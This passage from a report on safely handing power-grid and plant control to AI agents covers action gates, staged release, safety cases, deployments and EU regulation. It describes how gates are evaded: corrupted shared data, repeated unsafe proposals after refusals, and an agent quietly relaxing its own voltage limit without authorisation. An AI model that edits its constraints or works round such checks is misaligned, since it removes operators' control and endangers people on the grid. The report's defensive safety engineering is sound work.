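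The results for infrastructure are modest so far. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes an open-source toolkit, still under construction, that is meant to let many AI agents produce verified software and models. Researchers on a supply-chain project interviewed more than 80 people in the drug industry and built mathematical models of their processes. A grid project at Oxford, which ended in May 2026, aimed to coordinate electric cars, heat pumps and batteries and to connect its software to the gatekeeper. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* lists as its main outputs a method for coordinating large numbers of devices and a way for data centres to help stabilise the grid's frequency, but not a working gatekeeper.

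Dalrymple's leading candidate for a first demonstration was a verified firewall for the internet connections that power and water systems now use. There is good evidence that verified software can resist attack, because in an earlier programme by DARPA, the US defence research agency, verified components withstood sustained attack tests on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. But a firewall would not stop an authorised agent from sending a badly chosen export limit. For control itself, Ammann's plan describes a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller whose joint behaviour is certified, which is close to the simplex architecture.

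### TwinGridShield, step by step

Grid engineers already have trusted software for predicting what a command will do. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* makes it a central design rule that such software, and not the language model, settles every physical quantity. Rafy (2026), in *TwinGridShield*, builds an action gate on the same principle. The agent has no credentials for the equipment, so every command has to go through five steps:

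1. **Typed command.** The agent chooses from a fixed list: change a generator's output, open a line, cut off a stated share of the load at one node, or do nothing. The gate rejects unknown targets and numbers outside the permitted range.
2. **Digital twin.** The gate copies the current state of the grid into a digital twin, a computer model of that particular grid, and tries the command there.
3. **Operating limits.** The gate calculates the new power flows. It checks that the grid is still in one piece, that no line or generator exceeds its limits, and that the command does not cut off too much load.
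4. **Refusal by default.** The gate releases the command only if the result meets every limit. Otherwise the equipment receives nothing.
5. **Escalation.** The gate sends a refused command, with the limits it would have broken, to a human operator or a separately certified controller.

The gate also keeps a log in which changes to old entries are detectable. A check typically took less than a millisecond on the test grid, which had 14 nodes and 20 lines.

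Rafy tested the gate on 1,000 proposals from a random program that stood in for a language model. In half the trials, which represented an agent under attack, the program proposed an unsafe command 84 per cent of the time, or 421 times. Checking only the format of the commands stopped none of them, because a correctly written command can still overload a line. A filter for suspicious wording let 210 through, and TwinGridShield let none through.

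As Rafy points out, this result shows only that the program follows its own rules, because commands were labelled unsafe using the same model of the grid that the program uses to check them. Even if the result is accepted, it falls slightly short of what the solar utility needs. The gate stopped all 461 unsafe commands in the full experiment, which by the 3/n rule supports only a claim that it lets through fewer than about one unsafe command in 150.

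The more informative experiment gave the gate wrong information about the grid and measured how many unsafe commands it then released.

| Size of the error | Load measurements off by up to this much | True line ratings below the recorded ones by this much |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.9% | 10.2% |
| 10% | 4.0% | 16.9% |
| 20% | 5.6% | 30.1% |

Optimistic ratings do more harm than errors in load measurements, because they all make the gate more likely to accept unsafe commands, while measurement errors are sometimes too high and sometimes too low and so partly cancel. A gate that passes 30 per cent of unsafe commands cuts their rate only about threefold, but even the lowest safety integrity level requires a protection function to reduce risk at least tenfold.

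Rafy suggests safety margins on the ratings, which would block more unsafe commands but also more safe ones. Margins would not make up for what the twin leaves out. The twin models only active power flow, so it cannot check voltage, the main danger on the solar feeder. It also checks one command at a time and does not test whether a series of acceptable commands could lead to a cascade.

If the agent can propose another command after a refusal, a weak gate is more likely to let an unsafe one through. For example, if the gate passes 5.6 per cent of unsafe commands and its mistakes are independent, an agent that makes three different unsafe proposals has about a 16 per cent chance of getting at least one through. The utility could limit this risk by sending the case to a person after the first or second refusal.

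### Why a gate must check every limit together

Refusing commands by default is safe only if doing nothing is safe. If a line is already overloaded, waiting may be the most dangerous choice, and the grid may need several commands to recover. A gate that accepts only commands leading to a fully safe state would block all but the last of these, so the agent could never complete the recovery.

*SiLR* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies how a gate should judge these intermediate steps. A gate that accepts any command that lowers the total overload can let one line get much worse. Suppose two lines are each overloaded by 10 units, and a command would change these overloads to 19 and 0.1. The total would fall from 20 to 19.1, so the gate would accept the command, even though one line's overload would almost double and that line might fail.

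No other single score avoids the problem. Consider two states of the grid:

- **State 1:** line A has an overload of 2 units, and line B has none.
- **State 2:** lines A and B each have an overload of 0.9 units.

Moving from state 1 to state 2 overloads a new line, and moving back more than doubles the overload on line A, so a careful gate should reject both moves. But under any single score, one state is at least as good as the other, so a gate that accepts every move that does not worsen the score must accept at least one of them.

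SiLR therefore compares the lines one by one. It tries each command in a copy of the simulator and accepts it only if no additional line becomes overloaded and no existing overload grows by more than about 5 per cent. It allows this small increase because the agent can choose only from a limited set of settings. The increases can add up, and an overload that grew by 5 per cent at each of eight steps would end up 48 per cent larger.

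Zhou and colleagues tested the gates on a small simulated grid, where a language model proposed the commands. Each attempt started with overloads that took several commands to clear.

| Gate | Recoveries in 21 attempts |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| Accepts only fully safe results | 0 |
| Accepts a lower or nearly equal total | 9 at best |
| SiLR | 21 |

The model recovered the grid more often with SiLR than with no gate, because each refusal made it look for another command. Zhou and colleagues separately examined 42,410 unsafe commands in states where both voltages and lines were outside their limits. Gates that used a single score accepted 41 to 54 per cent of them. A gate that checked which limits the grid was breaking, but not by how much, accepted 63 per cent, and SiLR accepted none.

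In 60 trials, the language model received malicious instructions or false readings, and SiLR prevented serious harm in all of them. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the failure rate still extends to about 6 per cent. The gate's simulator was an exact copy of the simulated grid, so these trials did not test the effect of the kind of model error that weakened TwinGridShield.

### A wrong record on the solar feeder

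A single wrong entry in a utility's records can defeat a gate that works exactly as its designers intended. Suppose the highest voltage on the feeder is 1.036, and the agent asks to raise a plant's export limit by 200 kilowatts. According to the gate's model, each extra 100 kilowatts raises the voltage by 0.005:

predicted voltage = 1.036 + 2 × 0.005 = 1.046

This is below the limit of 1.05, so the gate releases the command. But the records list a thicker cable than the one in the ground, and each 100 kilowatts really adds 0.008:

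actual voltage = 1.036 + 2 × 0.008 = 1.052

The agent had also predicted 1.046 because it used the same record, so its agreement with the gate is not evidence that the command is safe. This is a common-cause failure, like that of a relay that shares the agent's sensor. A voltage of 1.052 is not catastrophic in itself, but the record will cause the same kind of error when the gate checks any later request on that cable.

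The utility could block this request by lowering the gate's limit to 1.045, but that would also block every request that would correctly bring the voltage to between 1.045 and 1.05. On a sunny afternoon, those may be most of the useful requests.

### Evidence that the agent does not share

Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, measured how often shared evidence misleads a gate. The study simulated a feeder with 26 solar systems. Neither the agent nor the gate could see the feeder's true state, only measurements, forecasts and records, some of which were wrong. The 1,654 requests to export more power were deliberately difficult, and every safe one would have brought the voltage to within 1 per cent of the limit.

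A conventional gate that checked voltages in a digital twin approved 3 per cent of the unsafe requests when its data was correct. When an attacker had corrupted the data that the gate shared with the agent, the gate approved 95 per cent, even though it included a standard test for bad data.

Xia's alternative also reads a few customers' electricity meters, which report through a separate channel. It adds the predicted rise to the voltage at each meter and refuses the request if any result is above the limit. Suppose corrupted data puts the solar feeder at 1.036 when the true voltage is 1.043, and the predicted rise is 0.010. The conventional gate calculates 1.046 and approves the request, while the new gate uses the meter reading of 1.043, calculates 1.053 and refuses it.

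| Gate | Unsafe requests approved, with corrupted data | Safe requests rejected, with correct data |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 95% | 3% |
| Conventional, limit lowered by 0.5% | 71% | 51% |
| Conventional, limit lowered by 1% | 22% | 100% |
| With independent meters and a trial step | 3% | 22% |

The meters give far better protection than a stricter limit does, and at a lower cost. They work best when the gate checks requests against their readings directly. When Xia instead mixed the readings into the overall estimate of the grid's state, the corrupted data outweighed them, and the gate approved 32 per cent of unsafe requests, compared with 8 per cent for the direct check at a comparable setting. Attacks designed specifically for the new gate still got about 20 per cent of unsafe requests through, even after Xia had closed one weakness.

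An independent meter cannot reveal the wrong cable in the earlier example, because the meter's reading of 1.036 is correct and the error is in the predicted rise. To catch such errors, the gate uses a trial step, in which it first applies part of the request and compares the real rise with the predicted one. Raising the limit by 100 kilowatts is predicted to add 0.005 to the voltage but adds 0.008. If each reading has a typical random error of 0.001, the difference between two readings has a typical error of about 0.0014, so the discrepancy of 0.003 is about twice the noise. A 50-kilowatt step would halve the discrepancy to about the size of the noise, and the gate would often miss it.

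Xia's results for wrong records show the same difficulty. The new gate reduced the share of unsafe requests approved from 24 to 10 per cent when a line's properties were recorded incorrectly, and from 42 to 12 per cent when a solar system was recorded on the wrong phase (one of the feeder's three live conductors). The meters were less independent in the second case because the records that place each meter on a phase can contain the same mistake.

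The rejected safe requests were mostly very close to the limit, where a small meter error can change the result. Utilities could therefore reserve the extra checks for those requests. Suppose five of the solar agent's 50 daily decisions are that close and the gate wrongly rejects 22 per cent of them. One feeder would then produce about one false alarm a day, but 1,000 feeders would produce 1,100, or about one every 80 seconds. No control room could review these carefully, so after most refusals the old export limit would have to stay in place without human review.

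### Whether the agent can do the checking

Some agents check their data even without a gate. Xia gave three Claude models access to the independent meters, and the models usually compared them with the estimate without being told to. None of their decisions broke the voltage limit in 174 unsafe requests with corrupted data. But a misleading note in the data led two of the three models to approve unsafe requests, and wrong phase records caused further violations. Applying the gate to the models' decisions removed seven of the eight violations in these tests.

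In a further experiment, Xia offered the gate to two of the models as an optional tool. One used it in 93 per cent of cases and the other in all of them. Making the gate compulsory did not reduce their violations, because nearly all the remaining ones came from requests it had wrongly approved. Compulsory use made a large difference only for a simple program that never used the gate when it was optional. That program's violations fell from 72 to none, but the gate also approved none of its requests.

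When the agent is already careful, a compulsory gate only slightly reduces the safe power released, by two to five percentage points in Xia's tests. With the gate, the utility also does not have to show that every future version of the agent will be as careful as the present one.

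## Staged release and experience in working infrastructure

Action gates and relays limit the damage from a bad command, but a utility still has to decide how much control to give an agent, and when. A cautious utility increases that control in stages, with a deployment gate before each new stage. At each gate, the people responsible compare the evidence with requirements they wrote before the trial began. If the evidence falls short, the agent stays at its current stage or goes back to an earlier one.

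### What each stage can reveal

In shadow mode, the agent reads live data and records what it would do, while staff or an older program run the equipment. The agent cannot cause an outage, and engineers see how it handles real measurements and maintenance notes, which a simulator can only imitate. As with replayed records, engineers have to use a model of the network to calculate the effects the agent's decisions would have had.

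When the agent only advises, operators carry out the recommendations they accept, and the utility can then compare the voltage the agent predicted with the metered voltage. But operators reject the worst recommendations, so these results overstate the quality of the agent's judgement. The utility therefore needs to count the rejected recommendations as well.

Control within narrow limits is the first closed-loop stage. The agent changes a few pieces of equipment itself, within a range that engineers have calculated to be safe. Its commands now affect the measurements it reads next, with no person in between, so this stage can reveal errors that build up over several decisions.

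At the wider-control stage, the agent runs more equipment or makes larger changes. Many copies could now make the same mistake at once, a danger that a trial on a few feeders may not reveal.

Utah is using similar stages for a less dangerous task, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026). Since 5 October, the state has let an AI from Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments from a short list. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

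By the 3/n rule, 100 patients without an error would show only that the error rate is below about 3 per cent. That may be good enough for an acne cream, which a patient can stop using. The solar agent makes 100 decisions in two days, and a review the next morning comes too late to prevent equipment damage from high voltage.

### Deployment gates for the solar feeder

Suppose the utility has 1,000 feeders with independent relays that fail on one demand in 100. As before, the agent may create at most one dangerous situation in 182,500 decisions, or one in ten years on each feeder. The utility might set these requirements:

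| Stage | Trial | Needed to move on | What stops the trial | How control returns to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | 100 feeders for a year | At most four dangerous proposals in 1.825 million decisions | A fifth dangerous proposal | The agent never has control |
| Advisory use | 10 feeders for three months | Operators reject at least 90 of 100 planted errors | Measured voltages repeatedly differ from predictions | Operators ignore the advice |
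| Narrow control | 10 feeders for a year, with changes of up to 50 kilowatts | At most one relay trip caused by the agent, with a known cause | A second such trip, or a command outside the safe range that reaches a plant | Export limits drop to fixed low values, automatically or when an operator presses a button |
| Wider control | 100 feeders for a year, then all 1,000 | Before the final step, evidence that meets a stricter limit for the whole fleet | The same error on several feeders at once | The same fallback, on one feeder or on all of them |

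An agent that just met the limit would make ten dangerous proposals, on average, in 1.825 million decisions. The utility can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below the limit only if it sees four or fewer. An agent with a true rate one quarter of the limit would pass about nine times out of ten.

With 100 feeders, the agent would make enough decisions in less than four months to meet the limit with a clean record. The trial still lasts a year because a test from March to June would miss winter. If engineers change the agent after a dangerous proposal, the count starts again for the new version. A utility can avoid losing a year this way by finding as many faults as possible in simulation first.

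Staff time limits the size of the advisory trial. Ten feeders produce 500 recommendations a day, and reviewing them at a minute each takes one operator more than eight hours. Three months yield about 45,000 recommendations, which is too few to prove a low failure rate but enough to check the voltage predictions and whether the operators stay attentive.

The trial of narrow control is also too small to confirm the rate. An agent exactly at the limit would pass about three times out of four, while one at four times the limit would fail nine times out of ten. The trial's main purpose is to find out whether the agent reacts badly to the effects of its own commands.

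The utility needs a stricter target before it extends the agent's control to 1,000 feeders, because if each feeder only just met the present target, there would be about one catastrophe a year across all of them. If the utility wants no more than one in 100 years across all the feeders, each feeder has to be 100 times safer than the present target requires. With the same relays, showing this in shadow mode would take three years on all 1,000 feeders with no dangerous proposals from the agent. It would be quicker to add a second, independent protection device, or to narrow the agent's range so that fewer of its mistakes are dangerous.

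### Safety cases and who signs them

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In the British nuclear and offshore oil industries, the company that runs the plant writes the safety case and the regulator assesses it. The document sets out each step of the reasoning, so a critic can challenge a particular step instead of the whole conclusion.

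For narrow control, the utility would claim that this version of the agent, on these ten feeders and with these relays, will cause a listed catastrophe less than once in 1,000 years per feeder. That depends on four narrower claims:

| Claim | Evidence | Who signs |
|---|---|---|
| The agent creates a dangerous situation at most once in ten years | Shadow-mode record | The engineer in charge of the trial |
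| The relays fail on at most one demand in 100 | Relay test records | The protection engineer |
| The relays share no sensor or password with the agent | Wiring drawings and access tests | The protection engineer and an independent assessor |
| The list of catastrophic states leaves out nothing important | Hazard analysis | An independent assessor |

Only the claims about the agent and the relays are supported by numbers. The other two claims depend on engineers' judgement, so an out-of-date wiring drawing can make a figure like "once in 1,000 years" wrong. The whole case must be signed by a manager who is responsible for the network's safety and can refuse permission. The AI's developer can vouch for which model it supplied and how it tested it, but does not know the network's feeders.

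A deployment gate is useful only if the people in charge of it are willing to block a deployment. OpenAI blocked one in September 2026, when it shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model a few weeks before the planned release, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model acts as its developers and users intend. OpenAI both set those standards and judged the model against them. A model that passes its developer's tests still has to go through the utility's own deployment gates, because the developer's general tests do not cover a particular feeder's relays and cables.

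### Google's data-centre cooling

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control* (Gasparik, Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that Google and its AI company DeepMind developed a system in 2016 that recommended ways to save energy in data centres. MacSurfer's *Google just put an AI in charge* reports that machine learning cut the energy used for cooling by 40 per cent. About two years later, by August 2018, the AI was controlling the cooling directly in several data centres.

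Every five minutes, the controller collects readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and the system chooses the one that uses the least energy within a set of safety constraints. The local control system verifies each action before carrying it out, as Cooling Post describes, so it serves as an action gate. According to ITOps Times, the system has eight safety mechanisms and operators supervise it. ITPro's *Google hands over data centre cooling controls to AI* reports that people can take over if an action looks too risky, and that feedback from operators led Google to give the AI direct control.

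Under direct control, energy savings rose from 12 per cent to about 30 per cent in nine months, and Google expected further gains as the system collected more training data. Continued training complicates approval because it changes the controller after engineers have approved it. Energy savings are also weak evidence of safety. A utility would learn more from how often the local control system rejected an action and how often operators took over.

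### A chemical plant run by reinforcement learning

The best-documented case in heavy industry involves a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, though the accounts come from the companies involved. The column produces butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Weather changes disturbed the liquid level more than conventional control could correct, so operators had to set two valves by hand. Yokogawa, which makes industrial control systems, replaced manual control with a program trained by reinforcement learning.

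Yokogawa (2022) describes stages much like those for the solar feeder. The program learned in a simulator built from the plant's design data. Engineers then checked it on past records, including how it responded to problems, and on live data, where experienced operators judged its instructions. According to Yokogawa's undated article *"A world's first" is now routine*, operators also entered the program's valve settings into the control system by hand during the evaluation. When the program took control, the plant's existing interlocks stayed in place and staff had a plan for a malfunction. The team prepared for about 17 months before the 35-day trial, which ran from 17 January to 21 February 2022.

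During those 35 days, operators phoned several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. Operators who feel they need permission will stop an AI later than those who do not. A release plan should therefore state who may disconnect the system without asking anyone.

After a maintenance shutdown, the program ran the column for most of another year. The plant's owner, now called ENEOS Materials, formally adopted the program in March 2023. Yokogawa (2023) reports that it used 40 per cent less steam than manual control and had no problems, although outside temperatures varied by about 40 degrees Celsius. The program keeps the liquid within 5 per cent of its target level, and staff hope to reduce that margin to about 2 per cent.

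Plant staff put the AI's reliability at 100 per cent. By the 3/n rule, a year without failure shows only that it fails less than about three times a year. It would have to run for 34 years without failure to show that it fails less than once in 100,000 hours, the best rate that the IEC lets designers assume for an ordinary control system. A better reason for confidence was that the staff could stop the AI at any time and return to normal control, with the plant's safety equipment still in place.

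Yokogawa's accounts differ on which version ran during that year. The 2023 announcement says the same control model could remain in use after changes to the plant during the shutdown. The later article says a new, more stable version started work in April 2022, after the shutdown. If a new version took over, the 35 days and the following year are records of two different controllers and should not be added together.

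### Gas and electricity in 2025 and 2026

Yokogawa (2025) announced in October that controllers using the same algorithm were running part of Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Yokogawa calls these controllers agents, but they are not language models. They control acid gas removal, which they took over section by section in three phases. Yokogawa trained them in a simulator and connected them through its existing control system, so that the plant's safety functions still applied.

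In initial results, the use of steam and of amine, the liquid that absorbs the acid gases, was 10 to 15 per cent lower, and electricity use was about 5 per cent lower. Operators also had to step in much less often. A detailed evaluation was still under way.

Electricity companies say less about what their AI controls. Santee Cooper, a state-owned power and water utility in South Carolina, said in September 2026 that it would use AI agents to "execute multi-step processes autonomously", according to the trade publication Utility Dive. It planned to leave accountability and risk management to people. It declined to say which processes it would automate, so outsiders cannot tell whether the agents will handle paperwork or equipment.

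The utility is also adopting AI weather forecasts to predict demand. Errors can be expensive even when AI only gives advice. The utility's finance chief, Tami Wilson, said that a one-degree error can shift demand by about 100 megawatts, and that a power shortfall can cost up to $100,000 an hour in emergency power.

Emerald AI's software shows how two companies can agree on narrow limits in advance. When the grid is under strain, it passes on a utility's requests for data centres to use less power. The utility defines the largest reduction it can request, the shortest notice it can give, how often it can make requests and how long each reduction can last. The data centre sets minimum power levels that protect its critical work. Emerald AI says that its software does not directly control either side's operations and that utilities keep full authority over dispatch. This is a description of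 the design and does not include a failure rate. A utility and the owner of a solar plant could agree on an export range in the same way.

*A-CPES* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a proposed framework for putting language-model agents into energy systems, reports that few such agents have been built and that the prototypes act only on simulators. The Google and Yokogawa cases therefore provide little evidence about an agent that reads maintenance notes and chooses its own tools. They do show that companies can put trained controllers in charge of physical equipment in stages, behind conventional protection.

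### New York's inquiry into utilities' use of AI

Regulators also know little about which AI systems utilities use. On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission opened an inquiry into AI use at gas, water and electric utilities, as Walton (2026) reports in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'*. The order asks for information and does not report findings, although the headline calls it an audit.

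The order requires utilities to file a complete inventory of their AI uses and disclose their policies for managing them, according to Utility Dive. The commission will compare the policies with commonly accepted AI governance frameworks. The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) adds that utilities must report twice a year and state what kind of model they use, such as classical machine learning or generative AI. The first filings were due within 60 days.

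The commission says that AI systems may produce false information, suffer cyberattacks or fail in unfamiliar conditions, which could make critical infrastructure less safe and reliable. The uses it knows of are mostly advisory, such as predicting outages and analysing drone images of vegetation, but it says the full extent of AI use in the state's utilities is unclear.

The order defines an AI system as one that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. This covers both demand forecasts and closed-loop controllers, which carry very different risks. The inventories would be much more useful if they also recorded what equipment each system can change, whether a person approves each action, and how staff take back control.

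### What an absence of accidents proves

The accounts of these deployments include no accident caused by the AI. Even if no AI controller anywhere has caused an infrastructure catastrophe, that would prove little. Suppose 100 plants had each used an AI controller for five years without a catastrophe. By the 3/n rule, those 500 plant-years would show only that a plant has a catastrophe less often than about once in 170 years, which is much weaker than the feeder target of once in 1,000 years.

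Nobody can do even this calculation properly, because the number of plant-years is unknown. New York's regulators, for example, do not yet know what AI their utilities run. The plants would also differ in their controllers, protection and the harm they could do, so a good record at a chemical plant would be weak evidence about a power network.

An AI system's role in some accidents may also go unrecognised. In Wilden (2026), *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, an expert says most utilities could not trace an AI system's inputs, actions and reasons after the event. If an agent set an export limit too high because it misread a note, and a cable then failed, investigators who could not trace the decision might conclude that the cable was faulty.

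### What exactly the utility approves

A safety case must identify the system it covers, which is harder for an agent than for older automation. Zhang and colleagues point out that engineers can freeze a conventional solver's objective and constraints, or a trained controller's parameters and list of possible actions, then review and test that version before deployment. An agent's behaviour also depends on what it reads, what it remembers, which tools it has and which other agents it delegates to. Two copies of the same model can therefore behave differently if one has been running on a feeder for a year and the other has just started.

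Freezing is only an option for trained controllers, though, because an agent that could not read new maintenance notes would lose much of its purpose. A trained controller remains useful after an engineer stops it from learning, but operators do not always choose to freeze it. Google expected its cooling system to improve with new data, and ENEOS staff are still refining their controller.

One failure that Zhang and colleagues predict begins when an agent faces a problem with no solution. Suppose staff tell the solar agent to export at least 500 kilowatts and keep the voltage below 1.05, but one afternoon it cannot do both. The agent might raise the voltage limit to 1.06 and solve the new problem correctly. A check that uses the revised limit would find nothing wrong, even though nobody authorized the change. To prevent this, the action gate needs its own copy of the limits, which the agent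 cannot edit.

Zhang and colleagues would have operators approve the kinds of problem an agent may set itself, the constraints it may relax, the path the equipment may follow and the commitments the agent may make. They propose five levels of autonomy above no use at all, each with its own evidence:

| Level | What the agent may do | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Read information | Records that show every source and let engineers replay the agent's work |
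| A2 | Give advice | An explanation of why staff accepted or rejected its advice |
| A3 | Propose which constraints to relax, but not act | Sensible choices under rare conditions |
| A4 | Act within agreed limits | Every step stays within the limits, not only the final result, and no commitments conflict |
| A5 | Use all of its approved powers under supervision | Drills in which staff take over under rare conditions |

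This evidence has to come from rare conditions, not from many ordinary hours. The utility could grant an agent autonomy after a mild year, but the agent would need that autonomy most in a storm. The utility could get some of this evidence earlier by replaying past switching faults and storms, though only those it has recorded.

For the two highest levels, Zhang and colleagues also require regular drills in which operators switch the agent off and test whether staff can take over in the time available. Staff lose practice while the agent works well, and the agent's results don't show this. In Yokkaichi, such a drill would probably require staff to set the two valves by hand, which they now rarely practise.

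Zhang and colleagues also argue that an operator cannot usefully hand over only part of an agent's work, which runs from interpreting a goal to remembering the results. Without memory, for example, the agent starts from nothing every time. They give reasons but no measurements, and the claim seems too strong, because Google and Yokogawa achieved their savings with controllers that do much less. The argument is still compatible with staged release, because an operator can let the agent do all of this work and require a person's approval before anything changes. Zhang and colleagues would keep agents out of protection and other control loops that work in milliseconds to seconds.

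### Approval after an update

Changing an agent's memory or tools can matter as much as changing its model. Zhang and colleagues propose that operators retest the agent after any change to its memory or tools, because the system in use is then no longer the one they approved. Taken literally, this rule would require 50 new approvals a day for an agent that makes 50 decisions a day and writes notes to itself after each one.

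The utility can avoid this by keeping the agent's long-term memory in a file that the agent can read but not change. The agent proposes additions, and engineers review them once a month and approve them together as a new version. The agent learns more slowly this way, but it cannot gradually develop working habits that nobody has approved.

A new underlying model is a bigger change and should go back to shadow mode. The old version can keep control in the meantime, so this only delays the upgrade. With all 1,000 feeders in shadow mode, building a clean record takes only 11 days. But 11 days in April include no heatwaves, so the utility should also replay the previous year's records through the new model.

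Engineers can learn most from cases where the old and new versions disagree. If the two choose noticeably different export limits in 1 per cent of decisions, there will be 500 disagreements a day across 1,000 feeders. Staff could review the 50 that would raise the voltage most and a random sample of the rest. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both versions may rely on the same wrong cable record.

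If the new version passes, it can take control of ten feeders, then 100, then all of them. It may not need a full year at each step, as long as the relays, export ranges and fallback have not changed and the safety case does not depend on the old model's record. If the new version gains a new tool or wider permissions, the utility also has to repeat the hazard analysis.

The old version has to remain available in case the new one fails. ENEOS staff said they could go straight back to their current control model if the one they were building did not work. A utility that rents its model from a developer can go back to an earlier version only if the contract stops the developer from altering or withdrawing the approved version without notice.

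Each decision needs a record that lets engineers run it again. Zhang and colleagues propose storing the measurements the agent received, the documents it retrieved, the model version and the random seed, which determines the model's random choices. After an accident, engineers could test whether a different document or an older model would have changed the decision.

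## What laws and official guidance require

A utility that followed the staged release described above would do far more than current law in the European Union or Montana requires. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets extra requirements for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, including some used in infrastructure. Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 mainly protects the right to own and use computers, but one section covers AI that controls critical infrastructure.

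CISA and its partner agencies published joint principles in December 2025 as voluntary guidance. NIST's guidance is still a plan. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) outlines a supplement to NIST's general framework for managing AI risk.

| Question | EU AI Act | Montana law | CISA's principles | NIST's plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as control? | AI with a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property | AI that makes or strongly influences a "consequential decision" | Any AI in operational technology, with more caution the closer it is to control | Not yet settled |
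| What must operators or suppliers show before use? | Test results that meet thresholds the supplier sets | Nothing | Enough testing away from the live plant | "Rigorous testing", without details |
| Do they have to test predictability? | Tests must ensure consistent performance | No | Operators should know when the AI is likely to fail | Names deterministic behaviour as a need |
| Do they have to use simulation? | No | No | Recommended | Not yet settled |
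| Can people switch the AI off? | Overseers must be able to stop it safely | Legislators removed this duty from the bill | Operators should be able to return to conventional automation or manual control | Names fail-safe operation as a need |

### When the European duties begin

The AI Act's duties for high-risk infrastructure systems were due to apply from August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as cableways, apply from 2 August 2028.

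Systems already in use before the duties begin stay exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption applies to the design, so a utility that put its solar agent on one feeder in November 2027 could later extend the same design to 999 more feeders without taking on the duties. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, which is 2 August 2030.

The exemption gives operators a reason to keep old designs. Replacing the agent's underlying model would probably count as a significant change, so an exempt utility might keep a less reliable model to avoid the duties.

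### What counts as control

The AI Act covers AI used as a "safety component" in the management and operation of road traffic, digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Under the definition now in force, a component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure endangers them. The second condition seems to cover the solar agent, because a badly chosen export limit could start a fire.

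The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI systems* (2026) give a narrower interpretation, under which AI is a safety component of infrastructure only if it performs one of six safety functions, such as detecting dangerous conditions or supervising another safety system. The Commission excludes AI that only improves efficiency or reduces cost.

As a result, the Act may place strict duties on AI that protects a plant but not on AI that runs it. An AI pressure sensor in a water network is high-risk, but an AI that schedules the pumps to save electricity probably isn't, even though its mistakes could burst a main. Google's cooling controller would probably not be high-risk either, because its purpose is to save energy.

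The examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, an online list for companies, show how fine the distinctions are:

| High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|
| Monitors traffic and adjusts the traffic lights | Analyses traffic flow but does not change anything |
| Detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about critical functions, such as distributing load | Detects anomalies in grid data for an operator to check |
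| Predicts sewage overflows that affect drinking water | Predicts power outages and warns the control centre |
| Controls the fire alarms in a cloud computing centre | Predicts the load on a digital network |

The traffic examples sensibly distinguish changing something from only describing it. The two anomaly detectors are much harder to tell apart because an operator who checks an anomaly will often be deciding how to distribute load, so a supplier could reasonably put the same product in either column.

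The solar agent is also a borderline case. It changes equipment, as the traffic-light system does, but its supplier might describe it as a way to export more solar power. That description matters because the Act classifies systems by their intended use. Parliament and the Council limit the exclusion to systems that serve *solely* for purposes such as optimisation or automation, so the supplier would have to argue that the relays, not the agent, keep the voltage safe.

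In its draft, the Commission tells companies to consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm, which would help the supplier make that argument. Good relays might therefore take the agent out of the high-risk category, but the Act would then not require anyone to show that the relays are independent of the agent.

Suppliers cannot avoid the duties by dividing a system into parts. If one agent forecasts demand, a second plans the export limits and a third sends the commands, the Commission would assess all three together.

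The Act's stated aims include preventing serious disruption to social and economic life, which a blackout can cause, but the Commission's test is physical harm to people or damage to property. The Commission gives the example of an AI that forecasts imbalances between supply and demand on the grid. It accepts that forecast errors could affect grid stability and the supply of electricity, but says the system is not high-risk because its link to any harm is indirect. A utility that lists a regional blackout as a catastrophic outcome therefore defines harm more broadly than the Commission does.

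### Operators outside the European rules

The Commission would apply the infrastructure category only to operators that a member state has designated as critical entities. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing, points out that the same AI system is outside the category when any other operator uses it.

This makes sense if the danger depends on the size of each operator, but not if many small operators use the same AI. Suppose 200 small utilities each run the solar agent on five feeders. The agent could make the same mistake on all 1,000 feeders on the same afternoon, but perhaps no single utility is important enough for a government to designate.

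The infrastructure category also leaves out AI safety components in nuclear energy production, because separate treaties and EU laws govern nuclear power. The category may still include AI in a nuclear plant's ordinary electrical equipment. It also excludes the oil and hydrogen industries.

This interpretation is not final. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance company, the Commission has said it will adopt the final version by the end of 2026. If the court gave full weight to the words about failures that endanger people, many more controllers would be high-risk.

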